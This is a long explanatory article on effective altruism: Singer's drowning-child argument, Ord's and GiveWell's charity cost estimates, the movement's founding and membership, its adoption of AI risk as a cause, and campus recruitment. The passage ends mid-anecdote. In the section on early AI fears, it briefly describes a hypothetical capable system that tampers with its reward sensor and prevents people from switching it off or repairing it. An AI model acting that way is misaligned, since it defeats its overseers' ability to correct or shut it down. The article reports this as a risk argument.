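# Effective altruism: its rise, its disillusioned members and its influence on AI safety

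## What effective altruism is and how it began

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with one's money and time, and the movement of people who try to act on that idea. The movement formed between about 2006 and 2013, mainly in Oxford, in the United States and on the internet. Its first large concern was poverty in poor countries, but members also took up factory farming, pandemics and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A movement of perhaps ten thousand people thus came to supply much of the money and staff for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI, chiefly from advanced systems that people cannot control.

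Members try to be impartial, giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as a neighbour's. They also compare whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming and AI risk, to decide where effort does the most good, which they call cause prioritisation. Most charities take their problem as given and ask only how best to work on it.

The approach owes much to utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, but members don't have to accept that doctrine. Ord and MacAskill (2016), the two philosophers who did most to start the movement in Oxford, told a conference that EA is much broader than utilitarianism and includes people who think that rights or equality matter in themselves.

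### Singer's argument

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the moral case decades earlier, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid, while its share of the development costs of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. Singer asked readers to consider a simpler case, in which a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. The man plainly ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes.

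The *Study Guide* to the essay on a teaching website about utilitarianism divides the argument into four premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. By giving money to relief work, we can prevent some of that suffering and death.
3. We can do so without giving up anything morally significant.
4. If we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

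It follows that we ought to give, and that keeping the money for new clothes or a new car is wrong.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, which Singer also offered in a stronger form. Under the stronger form, we must prevent what is bad unless we would sacrifice something of *comparable* moral importance, so a person may have to go on giving until another pound would cause the giver about as much suffering as it relieves. The weaker form requires people to give up only luxuries. Singer thought that even this would transform society, because it makes no exception for distance or for numbers. People may once have been best able to help those near them, but relief workers can now direct aid to Bengal almost as well as to the next street. And a bystander at the pond has the same duty to the child even if other people are standing there doing nothing.

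Singer gave more attention to a subtler excuse, that a person need give only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in the same position gave that much. He replied that not everyone gives £5, so a sixth pound would still relieve someone's suffering.

Many people find the conclusion too demanding. Singer answered that people's ordinary judgments do not show whether an argument is sound. He took more seriously the worry that a very strict moral code leads people to give up on morality altogether. He accepted that this was a question of fact, and guessed that what people think they can give depends heavily on what others around them give.

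The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah raised a different objection in 2006. He asked whether, by this logic, a man in an expensive suit should let the child in the pond drown, sell the suit and send the proceeds to a charity that would save several children. Appiah thought the man should ruin the suit to save the child. William MacAskill accepted the uncomfortable answer to a similar puzzle in 2015, saying that a person who could rescue either a child or a Picasso from a burning building should rescue the painting and sell it for charity. He later endorsed a definition that says effective altruists do the most good they can without violating moral constraints, including any duties to people nearby.

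Premise 2 is an empirical claim, so the strength of the argument depends on how much good a donated pound does. EA's founders focused on that question.

### What £24 buys

In 2005, Toby Ord, an Australian studying philosophy at Oxford, came across an exam question on whether we ought to give up a luxury whenever doing so would save a life. He spent a couple of weeks on it and decided to give away most of what he would ever earn. *An even more ambitious pledge* (Arepo, 2009), a post on the utilitarian web forum Felicifia, preserved the text in which Ord worked out what that money could do.

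The Fred Hollows Foundation, which treats cataract blindness, claimed to cure a person for £10. Ord wondered whether the figure left out overheads, so he went through every annual report the charity had published and added up its income, adjusting for inflation. It had received £24 million by the date on which it reported curing its millionth patient, which comes to £24 each. He then turned to his own career. Academic salary tables suggested that he would earn about £40,000 a year for 35 years. If he lived on £10,000 after tax, he could give £29,000 a year:

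£29,000 × 35 = £1,015,000

£1,015,000 ÷ £24 ≈ 42,000 people cured

Ord called the £24 very conservative because the average included the cost of setting up clinics and lens factories. Including those costs did make the figure conservative, but the calculation also depends on the assumptions that every patient counted had been blind and that none would have had the operation anyway.

GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, was already checking the first assumption. Its *Preventing blindness* (2008) examined the foundation's survey of 65 patients in Cambodia. Before surgery, 44% had been able to work, usually because they were blind in only one eye or had some sight in both, and 77% were over 60. The operations helped these patients, but "cured of blindness" is an inaccurate description of many of them.

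GiveWell (2009) also had difficulty estimating the cost of preventing blindness from trachoma, an infection that can scar the eyelids until the lashes rub against the eye. It used a price of $20 to $60 per operation and assumed that the condition returns in half of patients. On those figures, preventing one case of blindness costs $80 to $240 if half of those treated would otherwise have gone blind, but well over $1,000 if only one in twenty would have. The staff looked for the true share but could not find it.

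By 2017, GiveWell's *Update on our views on cataract surgery* had put the cost of reversing one severe visual impairment at roughly $1,000, while some charities advertised operations for $25. GiveWell had chosen a round number near the top of its range, partly to allow for the cost of finding patients who would not otherwise have come forward. At that price, and at $1.50 to the pound, Ord's million pounds would restore the sight of about 1,500 people. That is still a remarkable result from one academic's salary, but nearly thirty times fewer people than the 42,000 he had calculated.

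The same correction applies to the movement's favourite illustration. In *Taking Charity Seriously*, a talk at Google, Ord (2013) said that a guide dog costs about $40,000 and a cure for trachoma blindness about $20, so the price of one dog would cure 2,000 people. At the corrected cost of $1,000 a case, it would cure 40, which still makes surgery much better value. By late 2016, however, Giving What We Can, which Ord had founded, rated blindness surgery as only moderately cost-effective, behind drug treatments for other diseases.

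To compare sight with other benefits, Ord borrowed a unit from health economics, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). It is a year of life multiplied by a number for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is no better than being dead. Researchers find the number by asking, for instance, how many years in full health people would accept in place of ten years blind. Ord told his audience that the results may be out by a factor of two, but that this hardly matters when treatments differ by much more. In his earlier text, for example, hepatitis B vaccination cost $23,000 per QALY and a second chance at measles vaccination cost $4. This is a fair defence against errors in the unit, but the error in the blindness figures was in the count of people helped.

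### Comparing whole problems

Choosing between eye operations is easier than choosing between eye disease and nuclear war. For the harder choice members use a formula. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, traces it to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who devised the framework around 2013, and to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. It breaks the good that an extra dollar does into three parts:

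(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

These are the problem's importance, its tractability and its neglectedness. The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

Take an invented disease that destroys a million years of healthy life annually.

- **Importance:** solving 1% of the problem saves 10,000 healthy years.
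- **Tractability:** suppose that 10% more money would solve 1% of it, or 0.1% for each 1% of extra money.
- **Neglectedness:** the world spends $10 million a year on the disease, so one more dollar is an increase of 0.00001%.

Multiplying the three numbers gives 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.01 healthy years per dollar, or $100 per healthy year. If the world already spent $1 billion on the same disease and the other two numbers stayed the same, an extra dollar would be a hundred times smaller as a share of the total, and a healthy year would cost $10,000.

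Neglected problems therefore score very well, provided the second number stays the same as spending grows. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the movement's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, defends that assumption. It argues that people take the best opportunities first, so each doubling of resources tends to solve a similar share of what remains. The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that these definitions give neglectedness too much weight. Some problems may yield little until a large effort is under way, and MacAskill and two colleagues have since proposed a more general version that allows for steady or increasing returns. The results also depend on how a problem is framed. 80,000 Hours concedes that "malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" simply because it is a narrower and more promising target.

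The formula also applies to gambles by using expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people has an expected value of 8,000 lives saved.

This arithmetic gives great weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and many members believe that people matter equally whenever they live. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the key one. 80,000 Hours takes that view, and its scoring table puts cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points on the same row as curing cancer. Its staff describe such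 comparisons as extremely uncertain and very sensitive to a person's values.

They are also much harder to check than Ord's calculation. GiveWell could look up 65 patients in Cambodia and find that the £24 figure made the charity look better than it was, but no comparable record exists for a project meant to make extinction slightly less likely.

### Three groups find each other

Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky were in their twenties and working at Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund in Connecticut, when they tried to find out where to give their money. According to *Giving Well* (Gunther, 2015), they asked about 60 charities what they did with donations and what evidence they had that it helped. Most could not or did not answer. In 2007 the pair left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell to do the research full time. It made its first recommendations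 in 2008. The staff at first studied both schooling for disadvantaged children in New York and poverty abroad, but they dropped the American programmes because a dollar went much further overseas.

In 2011 GiveWell partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked funder, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025.

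Meanwhile, people were writing to Ord to ask whether they could join him in giving, and by 2006 he wanted an organisation for them. In the spring of 2009 he met MacAskill, then a graduate student called Will Crouch, in a college graveyard. They had planned to talk for an hour but talked for five. In the keynote he gave with Ord, MacAskill recalled that Ord told him about intestinal worms, quality-adjusted life years and existential risk, and that he thought Ord was "literally insane" about the last.

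The two of them and Ord's wife, Bernadette Young, a doctor, launched Giving What We Can that November. Members promised to give at least 10% of their income, until they retired, to whichever organisations could best use it against poverty in the developing world. Ord chose 10%, far less than Singer's argument requires, because it was a round figure with a long history that nearly everybody could afford. He also thought that a single promise would spare people from agonising over every restaurant meal. Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity* reported at the time that Singer was among the first to sign. There were 23 members at the launch. Within a year there were 64, who had pledged $21 million between them, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*.

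Ord also concluded from his calculations that his wife would probably do more good by giving away much of her salary than through all her work as a doctor. Members came to use the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. The case for it is that if a would-be donor doesn't take a job at a bank, someone else will, and that person will probably not give half the salary to malaria charities. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd, then a student, began offering career advice along these lines under the name High Impact Careers. They soon renamed the project 80,000 Hours, after the rough length of a working life. Earning to give was its most striking early idea. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, leading EA organisations played it down from about 2015, once billionaires had committed large sums and skilled people seemed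 scarcer than money.

The third group was an online community. The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, and the discussion site LessWrong followed in 2009. Their readers called themselves rationalists and wanted to hold more accurate beliefs and act on them more effectively. Many also followed the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Ord says he introduced the rationalists to GiveWell, and that they took to it because they wanted to think about charity quantitatively. They soon began discussing "optimal philanthropy".

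The forum Felicifia was another meeting place from 2006. Ord, MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, all posted there, as did several people who later ran EA organisations. The three groups had members in common well before they adopted a single name, and the rationalists brought a concern about AI from the start.

### The name

In 2011 the people running Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours needed a name for a joint charity they wanted to register so that they could hire staff. They also lacked a good word for themselves. The usual one was "do-gooder", "and it sucks", according to an email from that October that MacAskill quotes in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’*. After weeks of brainstorming, 17 people voted on 5 December 2011 on a shortlist that included the Rational Altruist Community, the Effective Utilitarian Community and the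 Big Visions Network. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) won clearly.

Nobody intended "effective altruism" to be the name of a movement. MacAskill thought the phrase too abstract to catch on, and he expected CEA to exist only on paper. But 80,000 Hours began using the term in 2012, a Facebook group adopted it that November, and TED posted Singer's talk on effective altruism online in May 2013. GiveWell, which had preferred "rational altruism", eventually adopted the term too. CEA went on to run the movement's conferences and forum and to support its local groups.

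The words were older. Readers of MacAskill's history pointed out that Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in 2007, and a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" had appeared in January 2003 on the wiki of SL4, a futurist mailing list. Yudkowsky declined the credit, saying one passing use hardly amounted to coining the term.

### Who the members are

The movement has no membership list, so the best information about who belongs to it comes from the EA Survey, which 2,078 people answered in 2024. Men made up 68.8% of respondents and women 26.3%, and 75% described themselves as white. The median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014. Of those who named a university, about 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and Oxford was the most common. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left politically and 4.5% on the right, and a quarter were vegan.

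Most were no longer students, though student groups had long been a main route into the movement. About 57% worked full time and 23% were studying. Research was the most common career plan for doing good, at 18.5%, followed by earning to give at 15%, up from 10.2% two years before. Among the highly engaged, 42% said their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important problem, compared with 12% of the less engaged.

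All these figures describe only the people who chose to fill in the survey, and its organisers suspect that less involved people are less likely to do so. The number of people answering the gender question also fell by about 40%, from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. The movement may have shrunk, or people may have tired of the survey.

Other ways of counting give very different totals. A 2019 estimate put the number of highly engaged members at about 2,300 and the whole community at 4,700 to 10,000. Giving What We Can has since counted 12,676 people who have taken its pledge. GiveWell says it has guided the donations of 150,000 donors, many of whom may never have thought of themselves as effective altruists.

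## How advanced AI became one of the movement's causes, 2000–2016

The concern about AI is older than the movement. On 27 July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax filings stated its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders at first meant to build such an AI themselves. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its turn towards studying the risks to 2005, but Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, was already asking whether a mind more capable than ours would help people or harm them, and how to design one that would help.

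### What the early advocates feared

People at the Singularity Institute feared that a system more capable than humans would pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Such a system could do harm without hating anyone. One of the clearest short summaries of the argument comes from a critic, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, in his 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote, roughly, that somebody may build a machine vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way in the next 20 to 100 years. The machine would have a goal and could reshape the world to suit it, and nobody could stop it. Because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things a machine could pursue, the programmers would give it a goal that left no room for humans unless they took great care. Yudkowsky called a goal "Friendly" if it fitted reasonably well with what humans want, and the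 institute hoped to work out how to specify such a goal before anybody built the machine.

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, including the resources people need to stay alive. The usual example is a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, it converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips.

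Karnofsky gave a less fanciful example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. The AI company DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari games by trying to maximise its score, which served as its reward. A much more capable system, acting outside a game, might find that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward to always show the maximum. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing the sensor. This would solve the problem as the programmers had specified it, but they would not have wanted that solution.

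### The arithmetic of the far future

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the reason for putting such dangers ahead of other problems. The institute sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote, according to Wikipedia's article on Eliezer Yudkowsky.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argued that reducing the risk of human extinction matters far more than settling space quickly. Our supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. But any delay we could cause would last years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would forfeit all that time. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

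A decade later he worked a more modest example. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in 2013, leaves out space travel and supposes only that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years. With lives of 100 years, the sum is:

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

Now suppose that some project reduces the risk of losing all this by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8, or one in 100 million:

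10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

The project has the same expected value as saving 100 million people.

Bostrom then considered a future of 10^52 lives, most of them lived by minds running on computers. He calculated that even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His figures actually give 10^30, which is ten billion times more. The mistake is very hard to notice among numbers this large, and it didn't change his conclusion because it understated his case.

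The argument needs some moral assumptions, which Bostrom stated openly: value adds up across lives, it does not depend on when a life takes place, and people who might never exist count as much as those alive now. For somebody who cares only about existing people, he wrote in 2003, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That is a disaster on the scale of world poverty, so choosing which to work on would not be easy. Bostrom thought the balance might shift if some people now alive could live long enough to benefit from settling space. The argument does not require all generations to count equally, though. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, observed that a dozen future generations would together outweigh the present one even if each counted for only a tenth as much.

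The sum depends just as much on the factual assumption that humanity will probably last the whole billion years once it escapes the present danger. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad later set out to show how calculations of this sort inflate the value of reducing the risk. A simple example shows how they might. According to Bostrom, people who have examined the question typically put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 10–20%. Suppose every later century also carried a 10% risk. Humanity would then last about ten more centuries on average, which at a billion lives per century makes 10^10 lives. The same small reduction in this century's risk would save about 100 expected lives instead of 100 million. To get the larger number, one has to believe that the present is unusually dangerous and that the danger will later become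 very small.

### Pascal's mugging

Some supporters of the Singularity Institute concluded that it must be the best charity, even if it had almost no chance of success, because the benefit would be so large if it did succeed.

But the same reasoning would justify giving money to anyone who claims that enough lives are at stake. In a passage reproduced in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), the journalist Dylan Matthews imagined a wizard who says that humans are about to go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. By the same logic, you should pay even if you think he is almost certainly lying, because a minuscule chance of saving 10^52 lives is worth far more than $10. Yudkowsky had already named this puzzle "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies believing in God.

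Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued about small probabilities in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Beckstead pointed out that when many people work towards the same end, each normally has only a small chance of making the difference. A voter in a swing state has perhaps a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks the voter is falling for Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky replied that small probabilities didn't bother him in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the figure. With the Singularity Institute, he had only a feeling that success was very unlikely, and he didn't trust his brain to produce a number small enough to match it. Beckstead said that we can often be sure a probability is above some minimum without knowing its exact value. This is a good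 point about the risk itself, but a donor also needs a minimum for the difference a donation makes, and Karnofsky couldn't find one.

The institute rejected the tiny-probability argument. Yudkowsky disowned it in 2013, and MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) explained that the staff considered an AI catastrophe *highly* probable if nobody acted to prevent it. If they had thought it very unlikely, they would have worked on something else. They accepted that an individual donation would change the odds only slightly, but compared donating to paying into a child's college fund each month rather than to buying lottery tickets.

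What would a probability that isn't tiny look like? Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, offered some numbers that a person in the field might believe:

- There is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30% chance that working harder and earlier can solve the safety problem.
- Five suitable people, working on it for their whole careers, would supply 1% of that solution. (Wiblin reckoned they would increase the world's effort by 20%, which implies that only about 25 people were then doing such work.)

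10% × 30% × 1% = 0.03% for the team, or 0.006% for each researcher

That is about one chance in 17,000. If a badly designed superintelligence would kill all of the roughly seven billion people then alive, each researcher would save an expected 420,000 lives, not counting future generations. Even if all three percentages were ten times too high, each researcher would still save an expected 420 lives, which is a lot for one career.

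The mugging objection therefore fails against anyone who holds beliefs like these. The remaining disagreement is about facts, and in 2015 nobody had good evidence for any of the three numbers. In *The Great AI Swindle*, the psychologist Dylan Evans (2015) accepted that superintelligent machines posed some danger but thought many other risks were more pressing and more probable. Wiblin acknowledged that his figures might be far too optimistic and that early work might do harm. The possibility of harm is worse for the argument, because if the work makes a catastrophe more likely, high stakes are a reason to stop the work.

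### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and in 2012 Karnofsky explained at length why he would not recommend it. He had three main objections to its argument.

1. **A "Friendly" machine would still be extremely dangerous.** Suppose that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the proof that a machine's goal was safe. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90% if its makers then switched it on. Complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and a small error anywhere would be enough.
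2. **The machine need not have goals.** Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to you. It doesn't then drive you there, and it has no reason to trick you into going. Karnofsky called software of this sort a "tool" and software that acts on its own conclusions an "agent". He expected that even very advanced AI could run as a tool, and he thought the institute was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.
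3. **The scenario was too specific.** Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant. AI might improve gradually and change the world so much on the way that any theory written in advance would be useless. He compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation itself. He said it had few impressive endorsements, published little and showed no evidence for its apparent belief that its people were unusually rational. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, but that if it did affect the risk of extinction, it would increase that risk. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints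 were correct or that the institute had not clearly answered them.

Karnofsky took the cause seriously, however. In 2010 he had written that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. In 2012 he still thought reducing existential risk was promising, and he suggested that donors who cared about it set their money aside until a better organisation came along.

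### What changed his mind

The three objections rested on an assumption about experts, which Karnofsky described in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that a topic this important must have its own experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong arguments against it. His best guess was that those arguments had to do with tools and agents.

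In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the dangers, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but didn't seem to have particular reasons for thinking the dangers weren't real. Then in 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for taking the risk seriously. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same points as the institute, only more carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it attracted a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that aligning a machine's goals with human values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his own distinction between tools and agents. A conference of researchers in early 2015 convinced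 him that the counterarguments he had been waiting for did not exist, and that there were no experts on the subject because no academic field specialized in it.

This is a good reason to stop treating silence as a refutation, but it is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because people who have never thought about a question can't confirm an answer either.

Karnofsky's other main reason was the rapid progress researchers were making with deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Both undercut his second objection. He had assumed that people would be able to look inside an advanced AI and follow its reasoning, but deep learning produced systems that were very hard to inspect. Reinforcement learning also seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools.

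He had also come to think better of MIRI's management and of effective altruists in general, and was more inclined to believe they had thought their arguments through. Muehlhauser left MIRI in June 2015 to work for Open Philanthropy, where he first looked into nutrition science, among other things.

### The quarrel at Google

By this time people worried about AI and people worried about poverty had been attending the same events for a couple of years. The speakers at the first EA Summit, in 2013, included Peter Singer and two technology investors who had supported the Singularity Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71% of members supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk, according to the EA Forum. They could choose several causes, so many must have supported both.

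The 2015 EA Global conference met at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. Bostrom and Russell discussed superintelligence on a panel with Elon Musk, Nate Soares of MIRI and the researcher Daniel Dewey. Matthews, who was in the audience, admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming but left worried. His Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) became the first widely read complaint that AI was pushing poverty aside. Several people at the conference had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Most of the members were white men and many worked in technology, and he wrote that the computer science majors had persuaded each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research. By 11 August, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its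 Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) had brought the criticism to people who run charities.

Matthews also thought that advocates were making up their probabilities. He didn't believe anyone could tell whether giving $1,000 to MIRI would cut the risk of extinction by 10^-17, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by 10^-66, which would make it useless. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that we can tell, because nothing is ever as unlikely as 10^-66. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he calculated odds of about 10^-65 that, in a given second, a tornado would pick up an AI researcher just before a meteorite and then a terrorist bomb hit him, combined with a tied Trump–Sanders election and two lottery wins.

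Alexander was right that made-up numbers still have to be believable. But his reply depends on a future of 10^52 lives, which makes the expected benefit large at almost any probability a reasonable person would choose. With the 10^16 lives of Bostrom's Earthbound example, a $1,000 donation saves a tenth of an expected life if it reduces the risk by 10^-17, and a thousandth if it reduces the risk by 10^-19. Both reductions are believable, and a donor would need to know which was right before choosing MIRI over malaria nets.

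Carey answered the charge of self-interest by arguing that critics would call people worried about AI ignorant if they knew no computer science and biased if they knew some. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI before he decided it was dangerous, and Bostrom had started out as a philosopher. Carey also objected that MIRI had rejected the mugging argument years earlier. That was true, but commenters under his post who had attended the conference said they had heard the argument there too. When Wiblin told critics that December to stop bringing it up, readers pointed out that Bostrom's published example multiplies an astronomical number of lives by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

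Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. On the panel, Bostrom had described the probability of making a difference as "low", and Matthews and others took him to mean that AI itself was a long shot. He later told MIRI that he had meant the chance of any one person in the audience saving the world, and he compared their situation to volunteering in a presidential campaign.

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism, speaking for themselves, replied to Matthews in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They described members focused on AI as a minority and called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor. They granted that the movement could be more diverse and that there was some truth in Matthews's complaint about self-congratulation. But they also said effective altruists should follow the evidence to causes they had not expected to support, and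 they did not promise that poverty would remain as prominent a cause.

### A bet on AI

In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to fund a programme of AI safety research grants, with most of the money coming from Musk. The next year Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky defended the decision using the movement's three tests. On importance, he saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years somebody would develop AI that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution had. On neglectedness, he found a large field working to make AI more capable and only a few organisations working to make it safe. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because the technology might be more than 100 years away and early work might be wasted. But he had come to think that researchers could already make progress on some technical problems, and that a patient funder could help a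 new field to grow.

He was much less alarmed than MIRI. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, and his rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not highly likely, because people would take precautions. He also worried about misuse by terrorists and authoritarian governments. The combination of a modest probability and enormous stakes persuaded him, so the movement's largest funder took up AI for a reason closer to Bostrom's arithmetic than to MIRI's forecast. Unlike in 2010, he now felt able to put rough numbers on the gamble.

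Karnofsky called much of this reasoning highly debatable. He thought a funder could easily do harm, for example by encouraging lurid press coverage that led to bad regulation. At first he committed his senior staff's time more than Open Philanthropy's money, and the large grants came later. He planned a formal review after about a year.

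## How the movement spread among students, 2011–2022

By 2016 the movement's largest funder was ready to pay for work on AI, but perhaps only a few dozen people in the world did it. Universities were an obvious place to find more, because students had yet to choose their careers. 80,000 Hours had been advising students on that choice since 2011. Over the following years CEA and Open Philanthropy funded a growing network of student groups, especially at famous universities, and by 2021 those groups were introducing thousands of people a year to effective altruism.

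Recruiters first measured success by donation pledges and later by career changes. MacAskill recalled in 2022 that every new Giving What We Can pledge had once been a cause for celebration, and that Ord valued one at about $70,000 in future donations. By 2021 CEA was counting career changes and valued each in the millions.

### Why recruiters wanted students

In late 2021, CEA advertised on the EA Forum for "Campus Specialists" to spend at least two years building up groups at leading universities. It argued that university is the last time most people seriously consider so many different careers. Claire Zabel, who made grants for Open Philanthropy, called this period "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans". She generally advised good recruiters to keep recruiting rather than earn to give, even if they could donate more than $500,000 a year.

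CEA also put a price on a recruit. It started from a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours that a person in one of the most useful jobs creates millions of dollars' worth of good a year. Suppose each recruit adds $2 million a year for 40 years. CEA discounted the future at 20% a year, so the first year's good is worth $2 million ÷ 1.2 today, the second year's is worth $2 million ÷ 1.2², and so on:

$2 million × (1/1.2 + 1/1.2² + … + 1/1.2⁴⁰) ≈ $10 million per recruit

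CEA hoped that the best specialists would produce about ten recruits a year. Those recruits would be worth $100 million, or a little over $80 million if they all started a year later. CEA's own figure was around $80 million, but it added that the true value would be several times lower because some of these students would have found the movement anyway.

A specialist with no experience would earn $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States. Even if CEA's estimate were a hundred times too high, such a person would create about ten times their salary in value, which is why recruiting looked so attractive. But this calculation depends on the $2 million figure, and nobody had a way to check what a year of work such as AI safety research was worth.

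CEA relied on an Open Philanthropy survey for evidence that groups worked. The 217 respondents were people Open Philanthropy expected to do a great deal of good for the long-term future. On average, they had first heard of EA or similar ideas at college age. They listed local groups more often than anything else among the things that had helped them most, and they gave most of that credit to university groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit given to groups of any kind.

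But Open Philanthropy chose the 217 people itself, so the survey describes people whom a longtermist funder already admired. It doesn't show how many of them would have got involved without a group. The EA Survey, which anyone in the movement can fill in, suggests that universities played a smaller part. In 2024 the median age at which people said they had got involved was 24, and the average was nearly 27. Both surveys can be right, since people may hear of an idea years before they act on it.

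Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, which analysed the 2020 EA Survey, found that students made up 46% of respondents who called their engagement "considerable", the second-highest of five levels. They made up only 32% of those at the highest level, slightly less than their share of the whole sample.

CEA later became less certain about concentrating on famous universities. In 2023 it argued that students at other universities were especially unlikely to find the movement without a group, so recruiting one of them made more difference.

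Volunteers could not reliably keep a group going. Stanford had a strong group in 2015, but its members graduated and moved away, leaving it with one active member for a few years. CEA wanted at least a dozen "Campus Centres" by 2024, each with an office and full-time staff, and told applicants they might manage a multi-million-dollar budget within three years. It soon discontinued the programme and directed applicants to Open Philanthropy, which paid student organisers through its own fellowship.

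### From the freshers' fair to a job

A student might first hear of the movement at a stall, at a talk or through a friend. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) described hearing Singer's story of the drowning child at a college talk by Zachary Robinson, now the head of CEA. Levov was working on a farm nearby, and after the talk he and his friends walked around the garden, raising all kinds of objections to the argument. He tried to forget it, but it began to bother him.

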